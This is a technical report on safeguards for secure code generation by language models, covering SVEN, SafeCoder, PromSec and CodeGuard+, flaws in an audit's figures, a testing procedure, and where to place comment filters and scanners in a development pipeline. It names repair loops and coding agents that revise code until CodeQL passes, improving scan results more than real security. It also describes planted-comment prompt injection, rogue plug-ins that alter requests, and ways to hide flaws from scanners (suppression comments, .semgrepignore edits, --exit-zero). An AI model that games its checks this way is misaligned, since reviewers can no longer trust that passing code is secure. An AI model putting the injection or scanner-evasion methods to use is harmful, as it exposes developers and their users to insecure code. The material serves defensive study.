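- **SVEN** places a short trained sequence of numbers, called a prefix, before the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. He and Vechev trained the prefix on programs from before and after security fixes, so that it steers the model towards the fixed versions.
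- **SafeCoder**, from He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, retrains the model on ordinary instructions mixed with pairs of secure and insecure programs. The training makes the security-related parts of the secure program more likely and those of the insecure one less likely.
- **PromSec**, from Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, is the graph-based repair loop that Lunghi and colleagues also tested. A second neural network changes the graph of the flagged code, and the language model turns the result into a new prompt and new code, until a static analyser finds no weaknesses or the loop reaches its limit.

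SVEN's prefix has a similar purpose to a security comment but consists of numbers instead of words. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev also tried an ordinary comment stating that the code was secure, but it gave them no control over the security of the code CodeGen-2.7B generated.

All three methods did well in their developers' own tests. SVEN raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's generated code that was secure from 59.1 to 92.3 percent, while the model's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent. SafeCoder raised the secure share to about 90 percent for six models. PromSec removed most of the reported weaknesses from 100 programs within 20 rounds. To check whether the repaired programs still worked as before, Nazzal and colleagues mainly compared the similarity of code graphs. They also ran 20 specially prepared programs on random inputs, and all 20 gave the same results after repair.

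These tests were not fully independent of the methods. He, Vero and colleagues used CodeQL to confirm the 465 fixes they collected for training, then used it again to score the trained models. PromSec's security score was the number of weaknesses an analyser reported, which was also the number its loop worked to reduce. SafeCoder's gains mostly disappeared on weaknesses missing from its training data. On those weaknesses, the share of secure code improved clearly only for Mistral-7B, from 57.7 to 67.4 percent. It went from 61.4 to 57.4 percent for StarCoder-1B, from 49.3 to 50.4 for CodeLlama-7B and from 63.3 to 62.8 for Phi-2.

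### The University of Luxembourg audit

In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues tested the three methods on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both functionality and security. They used 67 tasks with ten samples each, or 670 expected programs per method, and counted missing and empty answers in the total. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o each assessed the code's security, and the unit tests ran it.

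The table gives percentages of the expected programs. The last row follows from the share of programs each method produced.

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL alert | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| No Bandit alert | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Judged secure by GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Unit tests: worked and secure | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Unit tests: ran, but insecure or wrong | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
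| Unit tests: did not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No code produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0.0% |

The audit's figures of 37 to 60 percent are shares of all expected programs, although the audit describes them as the share of "secure" outputs that didn't work. They also leave out empty answers. Counting those as failures raises the total to about 67 percent for SVEN and 64 percent for SafeCoder, both above PromSec's 60 percent.

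Code can pass a security scan and still not work. In one example, PromSec's code had to read data from the `form` field of a web request, but it treated the request itself as a Python dictionary and crashed immediately. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the code secure, and it may well have had no security flaw.

Other failures were less serious. In another task, PromSec wrote working code that created a strong encryption key, but wrote it as a script instead of the function the task had named. The unit test couldn't find the function, so the program failed the test. A programmer could fix this in a minute, but an automatic pipeline could not use the code as written.

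Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They divide the rate at which programs pass CodeQL by the rate at which they pass the unit tests, for example 64.8 by 3.0 for SafeCoder. But CodeQL checks only for security flaws, while the unit tests also require the program to produce the right result. A secure program that crashes therefore raises the ratio even if CodeQL was right to pass it. The ratio shows how poorly a clean scan predicts usable code, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws CodeQL missed.

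### Changing only the comments

Tessa and colleagues also changed the comments in the prompts but not the tasks. GPT-4o wrote most of the new comments from fixed instructions. Some resembled a programmer's careless wording, and others reversed security advice, as an attacker might. For this test, the researchers used each method's original tasks and scoring, which relied on CodeQL for SVEN and SafeCoder, and on Bandit for PromSec. The table gives the share of code rated secure.

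| Comments | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Security advice reversed | about 81% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Rewritten as a student's question | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| All but one removed | not stated | 86.8% | not tested |

With reversed advice, the insecure share of SVEN's code rose from about 6 to 19 percent, and that of SafeCoder's code from 11 to 19 percent. He and Vechev had reported that SVEN was robust to prompt changes, but they had tested this on only one SQL task, where all of its code remained secure.

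Removing all but one comment is similar to using comment removal as a safeguard. It lowered the share of SafeCoder's code that was secure by only 2.2 points, so removing comments may do little harm to security when the input is harmless. Tessa and colleagues didn't test this on hostile comments, so the result can't show how much protection removal gives.

PromSec's score rose with every change and reached 98 percent when the researchers added 200 lines of unused code. Tessa and colleagues suggest that more complicated input triggers more rounds of repair. But the score came from Bandit alone, and nobody checked whether the repaired code worked. When the researchers repeated the reversed advice on CodeSecEval, the share of programs without CodeQL alerts rose from 98.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3 to 3.1 percent. About 71 percent of the programs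 did not work.

SVEN's results on CodeSecEval show why empty answers should be included in the denominator. With reversed advice, SVEN produced only 63.0 percent of the expected programs, down from 79.4 percent. As a share of all expected programs, those without CodeQL alerts fell from 66.3 to 61.0 percent, and those that passed the unit tests fell from 5.8 to 1.3 percent. Among the programs SVEN produced, the share without alerts rose from 84 to 97 percent, so excluding empty answers would make the attack appear to improve security.

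### Which of the audit's figures to trust

The audit also reports a "consensus" rate, the share of programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. The reported rates are 7.0 percent for SVEN, 10.2 percent for SafeCoder and 15.5 percent for PromSec. These figures can't be right, because every program that passes all four checks also passes the unit tests, so the rates can be no higher than 5.8, 3.0 and 13.3 percent, respectively.

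The figures for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's rates of 7.0 and 10.1 percent, so the calculation probably left out the unit tests. The same error affects the results with altered comments. The audit's headline claim that 3 to 17 percent of programs remained secure and working under attack is based on the consensus rates, whereas the range based on unit tests was 1.3 to 4.8 percent.

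The unit-test rates are the better figures, but some of the tests may be too strict. One published task requires the model to load a login token with Python's `pickle` format, but its test supplies a JSON token and checks for return values that the prompt never mentions. A model that followed the prompt would fail. If many tests have this problem, the true share of working, secure code is higher than reported.

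GPT-4o's rates are close to the unit tests' rates, but that doesn't show that it judged individual programs well, because a judge that rejects almost everything will always produce a low rate.

The alert rates from CodeQL and Bandit are reliable as counts of alerts. The changes caused by altering comments are also informative for SVEN and SafeCoder, because each comparison used the same model, tasks and analyser. Comparisons between the methods are weaker because SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and because PromSec, according to the paper, produced only one program per prompt.

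The joint test also had no untreated models, so the audit can't show how much code SVEN, SafeCoder or PromSec broke. For example, CodeGen-2.7B solves only 14 percent of HumanEval's short problems without SVEN, so much of its broken code may have other causes.

### The same methods compared with untreated models

In an earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) made the missing comparison by running the same models with and without each method on more than 2,300 Python tasks. They tested the three methods and a fourth, CodeGuard+, which adds security hints to the prompt and restricts the model's choice of tokens. They counted a program as secure if none of three analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) raised an alert.

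Most methods lowered the joint rate, the share of programs that both worked and raised no alerts. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks, PromSec raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs without Bandit alerts from 75.4 to 84.7 percent, but the pass rate fell from 50.8 to 31.7 percent and the joint rate from 32.2 to 24.5 percent. GPT-4o's joint rate fell only slightly, from 37.7 to 35.6 percent. CodeGuard+ improved the joint rate for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its hints after scanning code the models wrote without it.

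They also inspected 183 cases in which a method had turned DeepSeek-Coder's working but insecure code into broken code that raised no alerts. In 143 of them, the method had removed the code related to the flaw, much like the missing sort in `list_customers`. This happened in 60 percent of SafeCoder's cases, 68 percent of CodeGuard+'s, 75 percent of SVEN's and 92 percent of PromSec's. Other outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated.

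These joint rates still depend on static analysers. When the researchers checked a sample of Mistral's code with SVEN by hand, their table of results covered 42 programs, half of them insecure:

| Judge | Insecure programs caught, out of 21 | Secure programs flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

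Llama flagged every program, so its perfect recall didn't show that it could distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. Qwen was hardly better. Replacing a static analyser with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee a better test of whether code is secure.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a function written by SVEN that loaded a login token with `pickle`. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it, but CodeQL missed it. *Position* attributes the miss to the way CodeQL followed the data through the function's error handling. A simpler explanation is that the token arrived as a function argument, and nothing in the short file showed that it came from a visitor. *Position* also cites an earlier test in which 71.91 percent of SVEN's code was secure, but only 29.14 percent was both secure and working.

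### A procedure for judging a safeguard

A team can avoid most of these problems by testing a safeguard like this:

1. **Choose tasks and run the untreated model.** Each task should have both a secure and an insecure solution that works. The team runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguard, and changes nothing else.

2. **Use an independent security oracle.** If Bandit guides the repairs, Bandit can't be the judge. Tests that attempt a real attack are better, with manual inspection for flaws they can't reach. Before using a test, the team should run it on a known secure solution and a known insecure one. It should also check that the prompt mentions everything the test requires, which would have exposed the faulty `pickle` test.

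3. **Score function and security on the same program.** For `list_customers`, one test should check the order of the rows and another should try to inject SQL through the column name. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the functional, security and joint rates side by side, so readers can see whether a security gain came at the expense of function.

4. **Keep every failure in the denominator.** Refusals, empty answers and programs that don't compile all count as requests without a working, secure result. The team should also report working but insecure programs as a share of all requests. As a share of working programs alone, this figure can fall just because the safeguard broke the difficult tasks.

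5. **Test with and without hostile input.** This gives four conditions: each kind of input, with the safeguard and without it. Ordinary input shows what the safeguard costs in daily use, and hostile input shows how much of the damage it prevents. Tessa and colleagues recommend stating in advance what the attacker can see and change.

6. **Let the adversary prepare for the safeguard.** The person or program playing the attacker should know how the safeguard works and have as many attempts to defeat it as to attack the unprotected model. In the Luxembourg audit, the comments followed fixed instructions, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage. When Jenko and colleagues adapted their attack to the ASCII limit, the limit gave no protection.

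If programmers choose from several answers, the joint rate needs adjusting. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses the pass@*k* formula but counts only answers that both work and are secure, which gives the chance that at least one of *k* answers is good. Someone still has to recognise that answer, so the single-answer rate is the safer guide when nobody will review the code closely.

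The number of tasks matters more than the number of programs, because answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten answers to each of the audit's 67 tasks had the same result, the 670 programs would provide only as much information as 67 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 50 percent would then be about 12 percentage points instead of 4. A team with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new tasks than from more answers to the old ones. The team should also set some tasks aside before the adversary starts work and use only those for the final score.

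## Placing the safeguards in a development pipeline

Comment removal protects the model only if it runs after the last point where an attacker can add text. A security comment has to be added after this step, or it will be removed too. Static analysis of the output doesn't depend on the prompt, so it still works when an attacker controls the input.

### From the editor to the repository

When a programmer asks for the shop's customer lookup, the request and the answer pass through these stages:

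1. The editor extension collects the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files.
2. The extension sends the request. Other plug-ins on the same machine may be able to change it first.
3. The request crosses the network, in some companies through a gateway that checks outgoing traffic.
4. The provider's server turns the request into the final prompt and runs the model.
5. The answer returns to the editor, and the programmer accepts or rejects it.
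6. The programmer commits the code, a build server tests and scans it, and a colleague reviews it.

A comment in a dependency or a contributed file enters the request when the extension collects the code. The attack by Jenko and colleagues changes the request later, out of the programmer's sight, so a comment filter in the editor runs too early to stop it.

| How the planted comment arrives | Filter in the editor | Filter in a company gateway | Filter on the provider's server |
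|---|---|---|---|
| In a file, dependency or fetched page | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| From a rogue plug-in that changes the finished request | Misses it | Removes it | Removes it |
| From someone who intercepts the request after the gateway | Misses it | Misses it | Removes it |
| From a doctored front end to a commercial model | Misses it | Misses it | Removes it, if the model's own provider runs the filter |

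These entries follow from the order of the stages, and no experiment has confirmed them. They also assume that the filter finds every comment on both sides of the cursor. If the server adds documentation or other files after filtering, it has to filter those as well.

The filter is safest on the provider's server, but the server has the least information about where the text came from. Only the editor has a record of which file each line belongs to, so a policy of removing only outsiders' comments has to start there. The editor could label each passage for the server, but a rogue plug-in runs with the programmer's privileges and could forge the labels. The server has to remove all comments to protect against such a plug-in.

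An agent calls the model many times in one session. Between calls it opens files, runs commands and reads their output, and any of these can bring in new text. The filter therefore has to run before every call.

### Adding the security comment after removal

On the server, the difference between a useful security comment and none at all is the order of two lines:

```python
# Wrong: the filter deletes the security comment.
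prefix = add_security_comment(prefix)
prefix = remove_comments(prefix)

# Right: the security comment reaches the model.
prefix = remove_comments(prefix)
prefix = add_security_comment(prefix)
```

A programmer who types a security comment into the file can't control this order. If the provider removes comments, the request for secure code has to go in a system message or a project instruction file. But whoever can change the request can probably change those instructions too, so the request is safest if the provider adds it on the server.

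Jenko and colleagues tested a security comment only when a planted comment was also present. Once the planted comment has been removed, the security comment no longer has to counteract it, so the 14-point improvement they measured is a poor guide to the benefit of combining comment removal with a security comment.

### Scanning after the model has answered

A static analyser can even catch insecure code that someone inserts into the model's answer on its way back to the editor, an attack that no change to the prompt could prevent.

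A planted comment can still lead the model to write a flaw that no rule covers. It can also lead the model to write a suppression comment, so the scan must be set to ignore those. The analyser's settings need protection too, because they are often in the same repository as the code. By default, Semgrep skips folders called `tests` and `vendors`, along with files larger than 1 MB. A project can replace the default list with its own `.semgrepignore` file, and any developer who can edit the repository could then hide a whole folder from the scan by adding one line to that file.

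Bandit can take its command-line arguments from a `.bandit` file, which needs the same protection. Its `--exit-zero` option makes it report success to the build server even when the scan has found flaws, so a gate that uses this option never blocks anything.

A scan on the programmer's machine gives the fastest feedback, but a rogue plug-in could disable it. The scan that decides whether code may enter the project should run on a server, with settings that the author of the change can't edit.

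### An example with 1,000 completions

Suppose an engine returns 1,000 completions for security-critical tasks. At the rates Jenko and colleagues measured, 220 are insecure without an attack, 760 with a planted comment, and 620 with a security comment as well. A static analyser then scans all of them, and the team discards the ones it flags. If *v* is the vulnerability rate and *r* is the analyser's recall, the number of insecure completions left is

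1,000 × *v* × (1 − *r*).

The table uses two recall figures for CodeQL: 0.34 from Firouzi and Ghafari and 0.905 from Sun, Zhang and colleagues.

| Situation | Insecure before the scan | Left at recall 0.34 | Left at recall 0.905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 220 | 145 | 21 |
| Attack, no other safeguard | 760 | 502 | 72 |
| Attack, security comment | 620 | 409 | 59 |
| Attack, comment removal | 220 (assumed) | 145 | 21 |

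The last row assumes that removal restores the unattacked rate, which Jenko and colleagues did not measure.

This calculation shows only which quantities matter. It does not predict the results of any real pipeline, because its inputs come from different models and benchmarks. The vulnerability rates come from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The lower recall comes from GPT-4o's Python code, and the higher recall comes from 40 programs written for tasks whose likely weakness the researchers already knew.

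The analyser's recall strongly affects how much insecure code remains. Under attack, the better analyser on its own leaves 72 insecure completions, half as many as the weaker one leaves after perfect comment removal. A team will learn more from measuring recall on its own kind of code than from trying several wordings of a security comment.

The formula also assumes that the analyser's recall stays the same after another safeguard has prevented some flaws. That may be wrong, because a security comment may mainly prevent obvious flaws that the analyser would have caught anyway. At a recall of 0.34, the analyser catches about 258 of the 760 insecure completions. If the 140 that the security comment prevents are all among those 258, the analyser catches only 118 of the remaining 620 and leaves 502, as many as without the security comment. If the analyser would have missed all 140, only 362 remain.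 The formula's figure of 409 lies between these extremes, and finding the true value would require testing both safeguards together.

False alarms matter most in ordinary use. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, CodeQL flagged about 11 percent of the secure programs. At that rate, scanning the 1,000 completions generated without an attack would raise about 83 false alarms and find 75 real flaws. Scanning those generated with the planted comment would raise about 25 false alarms and find 258 real flaws. Precision would rise from 47 to 91 percent with the same analyser, because the attack leaves fewer secure completions to flag by mistake. A team that tests its scanner only on attacked code will underestimate how many false alarms programmers face in ordinary use.

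### GitHub's checks on agent code

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task, writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. According to GitHub, CodeQL scans the new code for flaws, and a secret scanner looks for passwords and access keys. Another check compares newly added packages with a database of malware and serious vulnerabilities. A language model also reviews the code. The agent tries to fix any problems before it completes the pull request, and a session log records what it did.

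These checks are free and on by default. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains that an administrator can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long on a large project. A team that relies on the checks should therefore look at the settings and the session logs.

GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends the CodeQL, package and secret checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI Codex. It reports that automatic validation has prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. GitHub doesn't say how many changes it scanned, how many alerts were false or how many flaws it missed, so we can't tell from this count how much safer the code became. An agent that revises its code in response to CodeQL alerts is also running a repair loop. In experiments, such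 loops improved scan results far more than they improved independent measures of security.

GitHub also filters some of the agent's input. The agent never receives comments from users without write access to the repository. GitHub removes hidden characters from user input and strips HTML comments, which don't appear on the web page, from issues and pull request discussions. This filter runs on GitHub's side, after an outsider has written the text, so it is in the right place. But the filter as GitHub describes it would not remove a readable comment in a Python file.

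A person has to review and merge the agent's pull request, and whoever requested the work can't approve it. This prevents a careless or malicious user from approving insecure code they requested, but the reviewer still has to notice the flaw.

### Checks on pull requests and repositories

For pull requests in general, GitHub marks the code scanning check as failed if any alert has the severity "error", "critical" or "high". If all alerts are less severe, the check succeeds and shows them as warnings or notes. A medium-severity flaw therefore passes unless a team changes the threshold.

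Since October 2026, GitHub has also offered AI Scan, which uses a language model to look for vulnerabilities. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), it covers code that CodeQL does not, including PHP, shell scripts and Dockerfiles. Its findings can't block a merge. It also doesn't run on pull requests from forks, the separate copies through which outsiders usually contribute to public projects, so it misses changes from the people a project has least reason to trust.

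GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes a version that examines a whole repository and lists its findings beside CodeQL's. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* that GitHub now presents pull request checks, Copilot reviews and repository scans as parts of one process. A whole-repository scan can find flaws in older code, which matters because a code model tends to copy surrounding insecure code.

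Planted text can influence AI Scan more than CodeQL, because AI Scan uses a language model that reads the comments in the code. Thornton found that fixed comments rarely misled reviewing models, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adaptive adversary was much more successful at misleading them. AI Scan can add findings to those of a static analyser, but it should not replace one.

### Warnings about hidden characters

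GitHub (2025) displays a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The Visual Studio Code editor highlights these characters by default. Both features help a person looking at the file, but a warning on a web page doesn't change what a completion engine sends to the model.

The warning also doesn't cover visible characters that look like others. *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), a post about the curl data-transfer project, describes this problem in how GitHub displays proposed changes. The hosting program Gitea highlighted a similar character swap. GitHub told the curl project that it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, curl added a job to its build server that scans every file in the repository and validates all Unicode text. Other projects can easily copy this check, and unlike a warning on a web page, it doesn't depend on anyone looking at the right file.

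### How other products treat suppression comments

Several vendors keep a record when a comment silences an alert. Semgrep's platform still creates the finding and marks it "Ignored". An organisation-wide setting, currently in beta, controls whether such comments have any effect. Palo Alto Networks keeps suppressed findings visible for audit and lets a company write policies that respond to them. SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* describes ways to report where programmers have used suppression comments.

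A record helps only if someone reads it or a gate acts on it. GitLab's *Document nosemgrep comment behavior in SAST* mentions a request for a setting to disable `nosemgrep` comments, because they let people bypass findings in the code instead of through GitLab's vulnerability management.

An add-on can also let anyone who can add a comment to the code close an alert. CodeQL can record suppression comments in its results, and Ecosyste.ms lists a tool that uses those records to dismiss the matching alerts on GitHub as "won't fix".

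The vendors' documentation describes what these features are meant to do, but not how many insecure completions they stop, with or without a planted comment.

### A single developer

A developer working alone can't put a filter on the provider's server, so the main defence against changed requests is to limit which software can change them. That means installing few editor plug-ins, getting them from reputable publishers, and using the provider's own extension instead of an unknown front end. Closing unfamiliar files also helps, because open tabs can become part of the prompt.

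An editor filter that removes comments is worth considering only for code from outside. Developers who write most of their own code would lose useful comments and gain little protection. A short project instruction file has fewer drawbacks and can list the fixes the project needs, such as placeholders in database queries.

Before accepting the code, the developer can also ask the model to criticise it, and should prefer criticism that identifies a line and proposes a change. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 64 percent of the programs were secure when GPT-4o's criticism was specific, compared with 56 percent when general. This difference doesn't prove that specific criticism made the code safer, because the model may be more specific about weaknesses it can already avoid.

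Bandit or Semgrep can scan each file before a commit. A second scan on a hosted build server takes little extra work, and a compromised editor can't easily switch it off.

### A company with a build pipeline

A company can send all requests through its own gateway and block direct connections to the provider. A comment filter at the gateway stops text from rogue plug-ins on employees' machines, and the gateway can add the security comment after filtering. The company has to weigh this protection against the lost completions, about a tenth in the test by Jenko and colleagues. It could start by filtering requests from the projects that take the most code from outsiders.

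The gate in the build pipeline matters more because it also covers code that people write by hand or paste from elsewhere. It should run on every pull request, including those from forks, and block any that fail from being merged. The scan should ignore suppression comments, and someone other than the author should have to approve changes to `.semgrepignore`, `.bandit` and the list of approved exceptions.

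An old project may already have hundreds of alerts, which would block every change on the first day. Bandit can compare a scan with an earlier report, called a baseline, so the gate can apply only to new alerts while the company works through the old ones. The baseline needs the same protection as the exceptions, because a contributor who can edit it can make a new flaw look like an old one.

If an agent has already revised its code until CodeQL raises no alerts, running the same CodeQL rules at the gate will find little more. A different analyser or a set of security tests is likely to find more. Combining Bandit and Semgrep may help less than it seems, since Lunghi and colleagues note that the two share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, including `eval`, `pickle` and XML parsing.

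### A provider of a completion engine

Only the provider can filter a request after it has crossed the network. Removing every user's comments would take away one of the main ways to steer the provider's product, so the provider could instead offer removal as an option for customers who work with untrusted code. The customer's choice should be stored in their account, because an attacker who can change the request could switch off a setting sent with it.

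Jenko and colleagues informed the affected model developers 45 days before releasing the work. Besides the warning about recurring strings, they ask providers to clean prompts and interrupt the repeated queries an attacker needs to prepare a comment. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, preparing a comment for one CWE took up to 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, and cost $5.80. A provider could look for that pattern of use, but an attacker can avoid detection by preparing the comment on an open model, since comments prepared that way also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

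If a warning about recurring strings appears only in the editor, the rogue plug-in may be able to hide it. An email or a notice on the account page is safer, but neither reaches someone who uses a doctored front end, because the front end's operator holds the account with the provider. The rule that triggers the warning also has to allow for harmless repetition, such as a licence notice at the top of every file.

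Scanning completions before sending them is harder for a provider than scanning code is for a customer, because programmers expect suggestions almost at once and the provider's server often has only part of a file. The provider could still run fast pattern rules on its server, but data-flow analysis belongs in the customer's build pipeline.
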